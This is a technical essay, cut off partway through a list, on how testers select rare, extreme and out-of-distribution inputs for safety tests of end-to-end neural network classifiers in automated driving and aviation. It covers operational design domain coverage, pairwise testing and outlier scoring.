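# Choosing Outliers, Anomalies and Corner Cases for Safety Tests of End-to-End Neural Network Classifiers

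## Why a random test set misses rare inputs

An end-to-end classifier is a neural network that takes raw input, such as the pixels of a camera image, and returns a class label, such as "pedestrian" or "traffic cone", with no separately specified steps in between. In cars and aircraft a wrong label can contribute to an accident, so engineers need evidence about how often the network errs and on which inputs. They get most of this evidence by running the network on inputs whose correct label they know and counting the mistakes. These inputs usually come from a random test set, which is a sample drawn by chance from the conditions in which the system will operate. A random test set gives a good estimate of the overall error rate, but it probably contains no snowstorms, so it is a poor guide to how the network behaves in one. Testers therefore add selected cases, which are inputs chosen by a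 rule that marks them as rare, extreme or hard. Most methods for choosing these cases were developed in road traffic and aviation.

### From pixels to a class label

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the certification company TÜV Austria, describes early layers as detecting edges and textures, and deeper layers as detecting parts of objects, such as a wheel. The numbers that a chosen layer produces for one input form that input's activation vector, so a layer with 512 units gives a vector with 512 entries. A tester can compare two images by the distance between their vectors instead of comparing pixels.

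The last layer produces one raw score per class. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive values that add up to one by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 5, 2 and 1 for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "traffic cone" become 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The classifier outputs the class with the highest value, and engineers often read that value as the network's confidence. This is risky because the values always add up to one, so the network returns a class even for an image that shows none of its classes. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods written largely by researchers in the German car industry, reports that image classifiers often give high confidence on inputs unlike anything in their training data.

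Developers work with three sets of labelled data. The glossary in the 2024 Concept Paper of EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, separates them by purpose. Training data establish the model's behaviour: an algorithm compares the network's output with the correct label and adjusts the weights to shrink the error, over many passes. Validation data help developers tune settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers. Test data serve to measure the finished model and have to be independent of the training data. (That glossary belongs to Issue 02 of the paper; in June 2026 EASA (2026) put a proposed Issue 03 out for comment.)

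Test data can easily lose their independence from the training data. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a pneumonia detection network whose developers randomly split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients into training and validation sets. Many patients had images in both sets, so the network could rely on features of the individual patient instead of signs of the disease. When the developers later kept each patient's images in a single set, performance fell. The equivalent mistake with road images is to put frames from the same video in both the training and test sets.

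Even a clean split supports conclusions only about conditions like those in the data. Distribution shift occurs when inputs in operation follow a different distribution from the training data. Houben and colleagues name changed weather and changed camera setups as common causes in driving. Inputs from that different distribution are called out-of-distribution inputs. But a rare input, such as snow at night, may come from the same distribution the developers sampled. If it appears only once in 10,000 frames, a random test set can miss it even without distribution shift.

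### No intermediate steps to test

The alternative to end-to-end design is a chain of modules with separate jobs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, give the example of a car that keeps its lane on a highway. An end-to-end network maps camera and radar signals straight to steering and acceleration. In the modular version, one part detects vehicles in the camera image, another detects them by radar, a third merges their results, and further parts find the lanes and decide what to do. A tester can check the vehicle detector alone. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *WOD-E2E*, a driving data set from the robotaxi company Waymo, that modular systems are easier to interpret and debug. End-to-end systems are attractive because they scale well and developers don't have to label intermediate concepts.

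Engineers of conventional avionics software start from written requirements ("the system shall...") and trace each one to the code that fulfils it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this tracing fails for a trained network, because the intended behaviour comes from the training data and nobody can read a weight as the implementation of a requirement. Structural coverage, the usual measure of whether tests have exercised all of the code, also loses its meaning, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and one test case can therefore yield 100% coverage. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) likewise holds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process, and suggests that regulators ask whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge-case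 conditions as well as normal ones.

The tester can therefore judge the system only by its behaviour on test inputs, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how many are needed. Suppose a tester wants to distinguish a system that fails at a rate of at most ε from one that fails at twice that rate. The worse system first fails, on average, after 1/(2ε) examples. With far fewer examples, the tester will probably see no failure from either system and cannot tell them apart. For a target of one failure in a million, the tester needs at least several hundred thousand random examples, and inspecting the system's internals cannot reduce that number.

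In theory, modular systems can do much better. If an accident requires three components to fail together, each fails once in a million, and the failures are nearly independent, the joint rate is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. A few million failure-free examples can support the rate for each component, but no conceivable test drive could support the joint rate directly. The weak point is the assumption that failures are nearly independent. The argument for it is that a car in a dangerous position is close and therefore easier to detect, which is plausible for ordinary traffic. But heavy snow can cover several sensors at once, and then the components fail together in exactly the conditions that worry a safety engineer. Modular designs therefore need rare test inputs too, although they have more places to apply them. A module that is itself one trained network has the original problem at a smaller scale.

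### How many frames a rare condition needs

If a condition occurs in a fraction p of all frames, each randomly drawn frame has probability 1 − p of not containing it, and a test set of n independently drawn frames has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of containing no examples. For a condition that occurs in 1 frame in 10,000, a random test set of 5,000 frames has a 61% chance of containing no examples (0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61).

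If a condition appears in a fraction p of frames, a test set of n independently drawn frames has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of containing no example of it. For a 95% chance of at least one example, this probability must equal 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p this is close to 3/p, so for a condition that appears in 1 in 10,000 frames, the tester needs about 30,000 frames.

| Share of frames with the condition | Chance that 5,000 random frames contain none | Frames for a 95% chance of at least one |
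|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.007 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.61 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.95 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.995 | 3,000,000 |

One example of a rare input tests very little. For a 95% chance of at least ten examples of an input that occurs in 1 in 10,000 frames, the test set must grow to roughly 157,000 frames. Even that is an underestimate for driving video, because the formula assumes independent draws. At ten frames per second, 30,000 consecutive frames cover only fifty minutes of driving, so a snowstorm may appear in many of them or in none. The effective sample size is closer to the number of separate drives, spread over places and seasons.

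Frequencies this low are realistic. Xu and colleagues used automatic rules to search 6,391,012 miles of recent Waymo driving logs for unusual situations, such as debris on the road or vehicles cutting in. The rules flagged 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept only 30% of those, or about 0.03% of the total. This figure covers all the categories together, so any particular situation is rarer still. It also depends on the rules, because strange events that no rule describes aren't counted.

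Some conditions that researchers class as rare are still common enough to appear often in a random sample. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) counts night driving as part of the "long tail", the many situations that each occur rarely, because it finds that 88% of scenarios in the widely used nuScenes driving data take place by day. Yet 5,000 random frames from such data would include about 600 at night. Combinations of conditions are much rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that 12% of frames are at night, 0.5% show heavy snow and 10% show a pedestrian. If these conditions were independent, all three would occur together in about 1 frame in 17,000. The true figure is lower because people tend to stay indoors on snowy nights.

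*Dash2Sim* (2026) notes that each additional hour of recording from a vehicle fleet yields mostly common scenarios, so rare ones become increasingly expensive to collect. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) also finds that rare scenarios are sparse in driving logs, and adds that standard benchmarks often under-sample the dominant risks.

Overall accuracy barely reflects failures on rare inputs. If a classifier fails on every frame of a 1-in-10,000 condition, its overall accuracy drops by a hundredth of a percentage point. Schweighofer and colleagues give a less extreme example, a system that looks for scratches on metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% are red. The system could score 80% on a random sample by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. On the road, a 1-in-10,000 frame still comes up often, every seventeen minutes on average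 for a single camera recording ten frames per second.

### What it costs to label the pool

A fleet can easily record images and soon gathers far more than any test needs. This large, mostly unlabelled collection is the candidate pool. If someone labelled all of it, finding the rare cases and scoring the network on them would be simple, but the labelling would take too much human time.

Labeling one image for a plain classifier is quick. *Distantly Supervised Road Segmentation* (2017) uses an estimate of one second per class to label a whole image, compared with 79 seconds to outline one object. With ten classes, each image takes ten seconds. But one camera at ten frames per second records 36,000 images an hour, so each hour of driving would take 100 hours to label.

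Labels take more time and money when a perception system must also locate objects. *Active Learning with Point Supervision for Cost-Effective Panicle Detection in Cereal Crops* (2019) cites median times from the ImageNet photo collection of 25.5 seconds to draw a box around an object, 9.0 to verify it and 7.8 to check for further objects. Labeling every pixel takes much longer. *KITTI-360* (2021) quotes 7 minutes per image for coarse labels and an hour and a half for accurate ones, and reduces the time to 0.75 minutes by having annotators mark whole street scenes in three dimensions. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (2020), a case study with the Hyundai Motor Company, cites a public price of 0.87 dollars per segment and worker. With five to ten segments per image and three workers for reliability, labeling one image cost between 13 and 26 dollars.

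Images taken in bad conditions, which are the ones a safety test needs, take even longer to label. Annotators spent 11,827 hours labeling 2,500 images for *MUSES* (2024), a data set of driving in adverse weather and at night. The easy images took 3 hours each, and the hardest took 8 hours and 40 minutes.

Software can propose labels, and the Waymo search relied on automatic ones, but its human reviewers rejected 70% of what the rules had found. An automatic labeller is also a trained system, so it may fail on the same rare inputs as the classifier under test.

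*AdaStop* (2026) sets the point to stop labelling at c/v, where c is the cost of a label and v is the value of finding a fault. Another label is worth buying only while its chance of revealing a fault exceeds that ratio. If a label costs 10 cents and finding a fault is worth 50 dollars, the threshold is 1 in 500. A condition that occurs in 1 in 10,000 inputs is therefore twenty times too rare to justify labelling random inputs just to find it. Testers need a selector, a rule or score that ranks or filters the candidate pool before anyone labels it.

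### Six inputs to a road-object classifier

Which selector to use depends on what one means by a rare or difficult input. Imagine a classifier that assigns each image from a car's front camera to one of ten classes, among them "pedestrian", "cyclist", "van" and "clear road". Its candidate pool contains these six images:

- A pedestrian at night in heavy snow. Darkness and snow may both lie within the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system has to work, but they seldom coincide with a person on the road.
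- A person in an inflatable costume, in good light and clear weather. Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving*, use a costumed pedestrian beside the road as their example of an object that training data barely cover.
- A uniformly grey frame from a failed camera. No class is correct, and softmax will produce one anyway. Bogdoll and colleagues treat sensor defects, such as dead pixels, as a category of their own.
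- An ordinary-looking image of a parked van in daylight, which the network assigns to "clear road" with a softmax value of 0.99. Nothing about the scene would draw a human reviewer's attention.
- A balloon drifting far above an empty road. It is an unusual sight, and the car should simply drive on. The instructions that *nuReasoning* (2026) gives to an automatic evaluator of driving clips make the same distinction: an unusual object is not enough, and the clip earns a high score only if the object affects how the car has to behave.
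- An ordinary image of a cyclist that an annotator has labelled "pedestrian". The network answers "cyclist", and the test counts a misprediction, an output that differs from the correct label, although the output is right.

A random test set usually holds far more wrong labels than examples of a rare condition. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong, on average, in the test sets of ten popular benchmarks. At that rate, a random test set of 5,000 images has about 165 wrong labels, while a condition found in 1 of every 10,000 images would appear 0.5 times on average. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that wrong labels persist even in data curated by experts. In one demonstration, correcting such labels and retraining a network reduced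 its test errors by 33.8%. Selecting images where the network disagrees with the label will therefore turn up many annotation mistakes along with the real failures.

No single rule finds the other five images and ranks them sensibly. Testers can search for extreme conditions, such as darkness and snowfall, or for data unlike the rest of the pool, such as the grey frame. They can also use the network's activation vectors or softmax values to find surprising inputs, or look for unexpected failures like the van, where the network does worse than its results on comparable images would suggest. Relevance to harm is a separate criterion, which places the pedestrian in the snow ahead of the balloon.

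## Edge and corner cases in the operating conditions

Before engineers build a machine, they describe the conditions it must handle. For an aircraft, they draw up a flight envelope, which gives the permitted combinations of altitude and speed. For an automated car, they list the weather, light, roads and traffic it will encounter. The operational design domain (ODD) is such a description for the system under test. Testers can use it to find rare inputs without running the network, by looking for recordings with rare or extreme values of the listed conditions.

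### What counts as an edge or a corner

EASA's glossary defines the ODD as the conditions under which an "AI/ML constituent" is "specifically designed to function as intended". The constituent is the trained model plus the components that prepare its input and process its output. An ODD consists of operating parameters, such as time of day, each with a range and a distribution, so it specifies which values the system has to handle and how often each should occur. It also accounts for cases where the range of one parameter depends on the value of another.

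EASA defines an edge case as one that is rare on one given parameter, meaning "low representation of the associated value in the distribution for that parameter". A corner case involves at least two parameters and "occurs rarely on all of these parameters". For example, if heavy snow makes up 0.5% of driving and unlit country roads at night make up 2%, heavy snow on an unlit country road at night is a corner case. The definition doesn't cover rare combinations of common values. Low sun and wet roads are both fairly common, so low sun reflecting off a wet road isn't a corner case by this definition, even though it is much less common than either.

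In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) define the same terms by extreme parameter values instead of rarity. Their edge cases have exactly one parameter at the minimum or maximum of its valid range. Their corner cases have "at least one", which would make every edge case a corner case. But they also state that their categories don't overlap, and all their examples of corner cases have two extreme values, so they probably mean two or more.

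Rare values and extreme values are often different. Zero precipitation is the minimum of its range, but it is also the most common condition in most places. Dusk falls in the middle of the range of light levels, but it is brief and therefore less common. A tester who searches only for extremes will collect many dry days and may miss dusk, so it makes sense to search for both rare and extreme values.

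Kaakai and colleagues illustrate their full set of categories with a model used during takeoff. Its ODD has two parameters, altitude from 0 to 15,000 feet and speed from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4, where Mach 1 is the speed of sound.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at a valid extreme | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
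| Feasible corner case | Two extremes together, inside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | Two extremes that the system has no reason to meet together | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where no airport has a runway |
| Outlier | Data outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Bad data that a processing error has placed inside the ODD | The same point, wrongly scaled to 2,000 ft |
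| Novelty | Data that fit every listed parameter but belong outside the ODD | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, when the ODD ignores an unusual air temperature |

EASA's glossary has the same categories and defines an outlier as any data point outside the range of at least one parameter. Statisticians instead use the word for a point far from most of the data, and such a point can lie well within the range of every parameter.

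The category also depends on whether the tester uses the ODD of the model or that of the surrounding constituent. Kaakai and colleagues suppose that developers have too little takeoff data from airports below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of at least 0 feet. The constituent still has to work down to −1,300 feet, so Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the constituent.

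Infeasible corner cases matter because a search for extremes will keep producing them. EASA describes them as "not part of the functional intent, thus outside the ODD". An equivalent for road vehicles is heavy snow at 30 °C. Each value may be within its range, but no fleet will ever record the two together, so a tester who doesn't rule out the combination will keep looking for it.

### From a list of parameters to a list of empty boxes

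The tester starts by listing parameters. Kaakai and colleagues sort these into three groups: environmental, such as rain, brightness or blur; operational, such as speed and angle; and system health, such as a failed sensor. For the road-object classifier, the list might include light, precipitation, road surface, object type, distance to the object and the state of the lens. The tester then gives each parameter a set of values, such as "day", "dusk", "lit night" and "unlit night" for light.

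Next, every image in the candidate pool needs a tag for each parameter. Clocks and maps supply some of these, but for others a person or program must inspect the image. Heidecker, Susetzky and colleagues (2023), in *Context Information for Corner Case Detection in Highly Automated Driving*, added tags to BDD100k, a large collection of driving images, for the time of day, wet or dry roads and dirt on the windshield, among other things. They had little or no data for some rare combinations. They suggest training separate models to recognize such contexts, which could then be used to find more examples.

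Even an accurate automatic tagger can return mostly false positives when a condition is rare. Suppose 100 images in a pool of a million show heavy snow at night. A tagger that finds all 100 but also wrongly marks 1% of the others will return about 10,100 images, and only about one in a hundred of them will be right. People still have to check the results, but that is far less work than checking the whole pool.

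With the tags in place, the tester divides the ODD into boxes, one for each combination of values, and counts the images in each. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, set out a procedure for doing this:

1. Group related parameters where possible. Type and intensity of precipitation can become one parameter, provided that the merger hides no difference relevant to safety.
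2. Work out which parameters depend on each other, and whether the dependence follows from physics or only from statistics.
3. Remove combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety.
4. Cut each remaining parameter into intervals, with finer ones where small differences matter more.
5. Count, and list every box that contains no data.

The group at the German Aerospace Center tried this on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its inputs include the relative altitude of the other aircraft, which the group divided into 100 intervals, and the time until the closest approach, which they divided into 60. An aircraft anywhere in the altitude range could still become a threat when the closest approach is a minute away, but only one at nearly the same altitude can when a few seconds are left. Rules like this removed roughly 60%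 of the boxes, and the group had 1.97 million rows of earlier simulation data to fill the rest.

That case study is easier than one involving a camera, for two reasons. VerticalCAS receives a handful of numbers, so nobody has to tag its inputs. The procedure also covers only parameters with a natural order, such as altitude or brightness. A road-object classifier needs unordered parameters as well, such as object type, which the researchers say require separate treatment.

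Removing boxes for statistical reasons is risky. Physical laws can rule out a combination entirely, but a statistical model can only estimate that it is very unlikely, and safety tests are meant to cover very unlikely combinations. Stefani and colleagues allow a statistical filter only if the certification authority accepts it. Otherwise they keep any combination whose relevance is uncertain.

The tester then fills the sparse and empty boxes. The untagged part of the pool may contain suitable images, or the tester can send out a vehicle to record some, perhaps in northern Sweden in January. Simulation is another source. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* describes a way to automatically convert formal descriptions of unusual traffic scenes into scenarios that a simulator can run.

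Checking that each parameter has the right distribution is useful, but it can miss rare cases, so testers who want those cases also need the count of combinations. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, propose such a check as a companion to the count. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ P log(P/Q), where P is the share that a value should have and Q is the share it has in the data. They rate a result below 0.05 as excellent and treat the share of an empty interval as one in a million. Suppose heavy snow should make up 1 in 10,000 images and the data contain none, while everything else is in proportion. The divergence is then less than 0.001, which still rates as excellent.

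### Why testers count pairs

The number of boxes, one for each combination of parameter values, grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with four values each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, boxes. A pool of a million images would average less than one image per box, and most boxes would be empty because images cluster in the boxes for common conditions.

Combinatorial testing, a technique from conventional software, requires the tester to cover every combination of two values rather than every combination of all ten. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair of parameters has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 720 pairs of values to cover. Each image covers 45 of them, one for every pair of parameters. A pairwise covering design is a list of ten-value combinations, chosen to overlap as little as possible, that together contain all 720 pairs. A few dozen images can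 be enough. Stefani and colleagues point out that EASA's guidance also anticipates pairwise coverage.

Many failures depend on only one or two conditions, so a test that includes every pair of conditions will trigger them. But a test set can cover every pair and still leave out a pedestrian in the snow at night. For example, it might contain a pedestrian at night in clear weather, a pedestrian in heavy snow at noon and an empty road on a snowy night. Small test sets normally have such gaps, because three parameters with four values each have 64 combinations, and 30 images can contain at most 30 of them. For ten such parameters, covering all triples means covering 7,680 combinations of values, which is feasible in a simulator but hard with a fleet of cars.

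Pairwise coverage also leaves out any condition that nobody listed. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) trained a network to mark railway tracks and other objects in images taken from trains and trams. Their data covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7%. The weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the lack of fog did not lower this figure. When they added artificial fog to the test images, the network's score, which measures how well the predicted area of each class overlaps with the true area, fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. Some of that drop may come from differences between artificial and real fog.

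Sahu and Carlan also tested a network that recognizes stop signs. It missed 3.33% of the signs in the original images and 32.6% after they added artificial snow, another condition that the labels didn't include.

One image is also enough to count a pair as covered, so coverage may rest on very little evidence. If the network is wrong on one in five snowy night scenes, a single image has an 80% chance of missing the problem. Stefani and colleagues note that, in software engineering, running faulty code reveals the fault only if the run also produces a wrong internal state and that state affects the output. Filling a box is comparable only to running the code. Testers can require a minimum number of images per box, say 30, but the number of images they need rises in proportion.

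### Turning expert descriptions into a search

A grid of values describes a traffic scene only crudely. An expert might worry about "glare from oncoming cars at night", which involves the time of day, another vehicle, its direction and its headlights. An ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of things, their properties and the relations between them that a computer can search, can express this. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that ontologies are increasingly popular for describing ODDs, because complex ODDs don't fit into a simple tree of categories.

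Tülleners, Moers and colleagues (2023), in *A Semi-Automated Corner Case Detection and Evaluation Pipeline*, use an ontology to search existing driving data. They use "corner case" more broadly than EASA, for any situation that may cause wrong detections and, as a result, an unexpected situation on the road. Experts list these situations in a spreadsheet, with a cause and the sensor affected, and the researchers then describe each one in the ontology. For example, they describe a traffic jam as at least ten vehicles going in the same direction as a slow-moving test car. Someone also has to match the ontology's terms to the labels in the data, because the ontology distinguishes food trucks from post vehicles, but the data may only have "truck". A script then finds all the matching scenes.

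They tried seven descriptions on the validation part of nuScenes, which has 150 scenes of 20 seconds each. The descriptions included glare at night, traffic jams, people in wheelchairs, traffic cones on the street and two problems caused by rain. The search returned 2,025 of 6,019 frames and about 27% of all labelled objects, which is far too many for rare cases. The main cause was the way nuScenes records rain. It describes weather only in short informal notes about each scene, so the script had to mark every frame of a scene whose note mentioned rain. A plain keyword search would also match "no rain", so the researchers used language-processing tools to reduce such errors.

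The wheelchair search found nothing, which is useful because the developers learn from it what they still need to record. They could not have learned this from a score that only ranks existing images.

Tülleners and colleagues then checked whether the selected objects were difficult for a real network. They ran CenterFusion, which detects objects from camera and radar data, and counted the objects it missed. On average, 57% of the selected cases were real failures. The researchers had expected around 50% because CenterFusion was a weak detector. They don't report how often it missed the objects that the search had left out, so it is hard to know whether the experts' descriptions picked out difficult objects or whether CenterFusion missed a large share of all objects.

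### Corners among the activation vectors

Both the grid and the ontology use parameters that people have named. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea of a corner to the network's own activation vectors, treating each unit of a chosen layer as a parameter.

A simple safety monitor records the smallest and largest value that each unit produces on the training data. These limits form a box with one dimension per unit. During operation, the monitor rejects any input whose activation vector falls outside the box. (A monitor can also use several smaller boxes.) The weakness of this approach is near the corners of the box, where many units are close to their limits at once. The monitor accepts an input there even if no training image produced that combination, because each value is within its own limits.

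A box for d units has 2ᵈ corners, since each unit can be near its lower or upper limit. One experiment by Cheng and colleagues uses 40 units, which gives about 1.1 trillion corners. The network was trained on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, so at least 99.99999% of the corners contain no training data. A tester has to decide which corners to examine first, and Cheng and colleagues choose those farthest from all the training data.

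To find these cases, the method turns each activation vector into a string of zeros and ones. With three digits per unit, the four ranges from the lower limit to the upper limit become 000, 001, 011 and 111. Each step up changes one digit, so the Hamming distance between two strings, which is the number of digits in which they differ, equals the number of steps between them.

A layer with only two units has four corners: 000000, 000111, 111000 and 111111. In the paper's example, training images occupy the first and last corners and leave the middle two empty. One training image has the string 011000, which differs from 111000 in a single digit, so the method drops that corner as too close to known data. The nearest training string to 000111 differs in two digits, so the method keeps that corner.

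With 40 units there are too many corners to list and compare one by one. Cheng and colleagues store the strings in a binary decision diagram, a graph that represents a large set of strings compactly by merging the parts they have in common. A computer can combine or subtract whole sets in this form without listing their members. It subtracts the training strings from the set of all corners, which leaves the empty ones. It then adds every string within a chosen Hamming distance of a training string to the training set and subtracts this larger set, which leaves only the remote corners.

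Cheng and colleagues sampled ten points from each of 1,000 such corners and fed them into the rest of the network. On MNIST, the network gave many of these points a high softmax value for some digit, although nothing in the training data supported it. They then retrained the later layers to give every digit a value of about 0.1 at these points. The retrained network no longer favored any digit there, and its accuracy on the test images hardly changed, from 98.8% to 98.84%.

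These points are activation vectors, but a safety test needs images. Cheng and colleagues first looked for the part of an image that drives each unit, so that they could assemble new images from such parts. This failed because the same area of a speed-limit sign could push a unit towards both its maximum and its minimum. They then altered existing images step by step until the activation vector moved into a chosen corner. This sometimes worked, and in one case the network read an altered "1" as a "4". But small corners were often hard to reach, and the researchers couldn't say whether any image could produce a vector inside them. Some of the confident answers may therefore be for inputs that no camera will ever produce.

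A tester with a large pool of recorded images could avoid this problem by computing the string for each one and selecting those in or near an empty corner, so that every selected case is a real image. But someone would have to look at the selected images to learn what they had in common, and a search by ordinary distance from the training data might find many of the same ones.

### The six images, and the parameters nobody listed

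Of the six images in the example pool, the pedestrian in the snow at night suits this approach best. An ODD for a road-object classifier will almost certainly include light, precipitation and object type, and the image shows a combination of these with very few examples. It may not be a corner case in EASA's sense, because if 12% of frames are at night and 10% show a pedestrian, only the snow is clearly rare. It is still a corner case under the definition by extremes, because darkness and heavy snowfall are both at the end of their ranges.

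The tester will find the grey frame if the operating conditions include the health of the camera, as Kaakai and colleagues recommend. The tester will find the person in the inflatable costume only if the conditions include clothing. In a grid with "pedestrian", "daylight" and "dry", that image falls in the same cell as thousands of images of ordinary pedestrians. An ontology is more likely to separate it from them because it can describe a person's appearance, but only if an expert has written the description and the data have a matching label.

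The selector can't single out the parked van in daylight, because all the van's values are common and the selector doesn't use the network's output. The search will probably miss the balloon too. If the list did include objects in the air, the search would select the balloon and give it the same priority as the pedestrian, because a count of boxes doesn't measure danger.

The mislabelled cyclist is an ordinary image, so the selector will probably not pick it. That is an advantage over methods that look for disagreement between network and label. But wrong labels can still do damage if the tags for object type come from the labels. A cyclist in the snow labelled "pedestrian" will then fill the box for pedestrians in the snow, and the tester will stop looking for a real one.

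Supporters of the approach can reply that the list doesn't have to be complete at the start. Kaakai and colleagues expect engineers to discover gaps during testing and in service, and then to add parameters or change ranges. In their takeoff example, heavy cargo aircraft turn out to exceed Mach 0.4, so the engineers extend the range to Mach 0.5. Sahu and Carlan could add fog in the same way. An eleventh parameter with four values would quadruple the number of boxes to about 4.2 million, but would increase the number of pairs only from 720 to 880. Tagging the whole pool again would take more work than covering the extra pairs.

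This reply works well for conditions that someone can name after a failure, but somebody has to notice the failure first, possibly on the road. A more basic difficulty is that engineers often turn to machine learning because they can't specify the operating conditions fully, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) observes. Nobody can write down everything that makes a shape recognizable as a pedestrian, and a complete list of what makes a pedestrian hard to recognize is probably no easier to write. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) object for similar reasons to handling corner cases category by category. They argue that this doesn't scale and ignores how far a network can generalize from its training data.

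*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work left to experts by building the ODD from recorded data. According to the paper, the range of a parameter is often obvious, but the way parameters influence each other can be almost impossible to write down in advance, especially where weather is involved. Each recorded point gets a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance, and a condition belongs to the ODD if the combined value of these functions is high enough. This captures dependencies that nobody has described, but it can also hide rare cases. If the fleet has never recorded a snowy night, that condition will probably fall outside the ODD, whereas a grid drawn up by experts would have shown it as an empty box. The method also works only with the parameters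 that somebody chose to record, so it is no better than the grid at finding the costume.

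## Outliers and anomalies in the data

A selector that compares whole images ranks each image in the candidate pool by how much it differs from the others. It needs no list of parameters, so it could find the person in the inflatable costume even if nobody thought to record clothing. It also needs no labels or judgement of whether the classifier is right, so a tester can run it on millions of frames with little effort.

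### What makes an image an outlier

Most authors start from the statistician Douglas Hawkins's 1980 definition of an outlier as an observation so unlike the rest of the data "as to arouse suspicions that it was generated by a different mechanism" (quoted in Kriegel, Kröger and Zimek, *Outlier Detection Techniques*, 2009). A tester can measure how unlike the rest an image is, but has to guess the mechanism. For example, snow at night and a grey frame both look very different from a dry street at noon, but the snow comes from the same weather and traffic as every other frame, while the grey frame comes from a broken camera.

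Some authors use separate words for these cases. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) illustrates the difference with a collection of cat pictures. A dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution. A LaPerm, a rare cat breed, is an outlier because it is an improbable member of the same distribution. A new cat breed is a novelty because the distribution has changed. On the road, the grey frame would be an anomaly, the pedestrian in the snow an outlier, and the first electric scooters in a city novelties.

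This usage is not settled. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) describes one attempt to separate the terms by whether the data have labels, using "outlier" for unlabelled data and "anomaly" and "novelty" for labelled data. Ruff and colleagues themselves call all three anomalies because the methods for finding them are essentially the same. Each estimates the density p(x) of normal data and flags points where p(x) is below some threshold τ.

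An input can be an outlier in the pool without being out-of-distribution. Snowy nights, for example, may be rare in the pool but well represented in the training data because developers deliberately collected them. Conversely, when a fleet enters a new country, streets that are common in the pool may be unlike anything in the training data. A tester therefore has to choose between comparing each input with the rest of the pool, to find what is rare on the road, and comparing it with the training data, to find what the network had little chance to learn.

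### Odd only in its setting

The grey frame is a point anomaly, meaning it is odd on its own. A contextual anomaly is odd only in its setting. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a mean daily temperature below freezing, which would be an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but not in Antarctica. Mathematically, the density p(x) becomes a conditional density p(x|t), where t is the context.

A cyclist on a motorway is a contextual anomaly. Cyclists and motorways are both common, so this is one of the rare combinations of common values that EASA's definition of a corner case leaves out. A tester can search for such frames by comparing motorway frames only with other motorway frames, but this requires a tag for the type of road, so the tester must still name at least one parameter in advance.

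Data can also contain group anomalies, in which individually normal items form an abnormal set. If a camera freezes and delivers the same good picture of a street for a minute, no single frame is unusual, so a selector that scores images one at a time will miss the fault.

### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

The simplest selector measures how far an image is from its neighbours. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, do this with activation vectors:

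1. Run every training image through the network and store its activation vector φ(x) from the layer just before the class scores.
2. Divide each vector by its length, z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖, so that only its direction matters.
3. Do the same for the new image, which gives z*, and measure the distance from z* to every stored vector.
4. Sort the distances and take the k-th smallest as the score, r = ‖z* − z₍ₖ₎‖.

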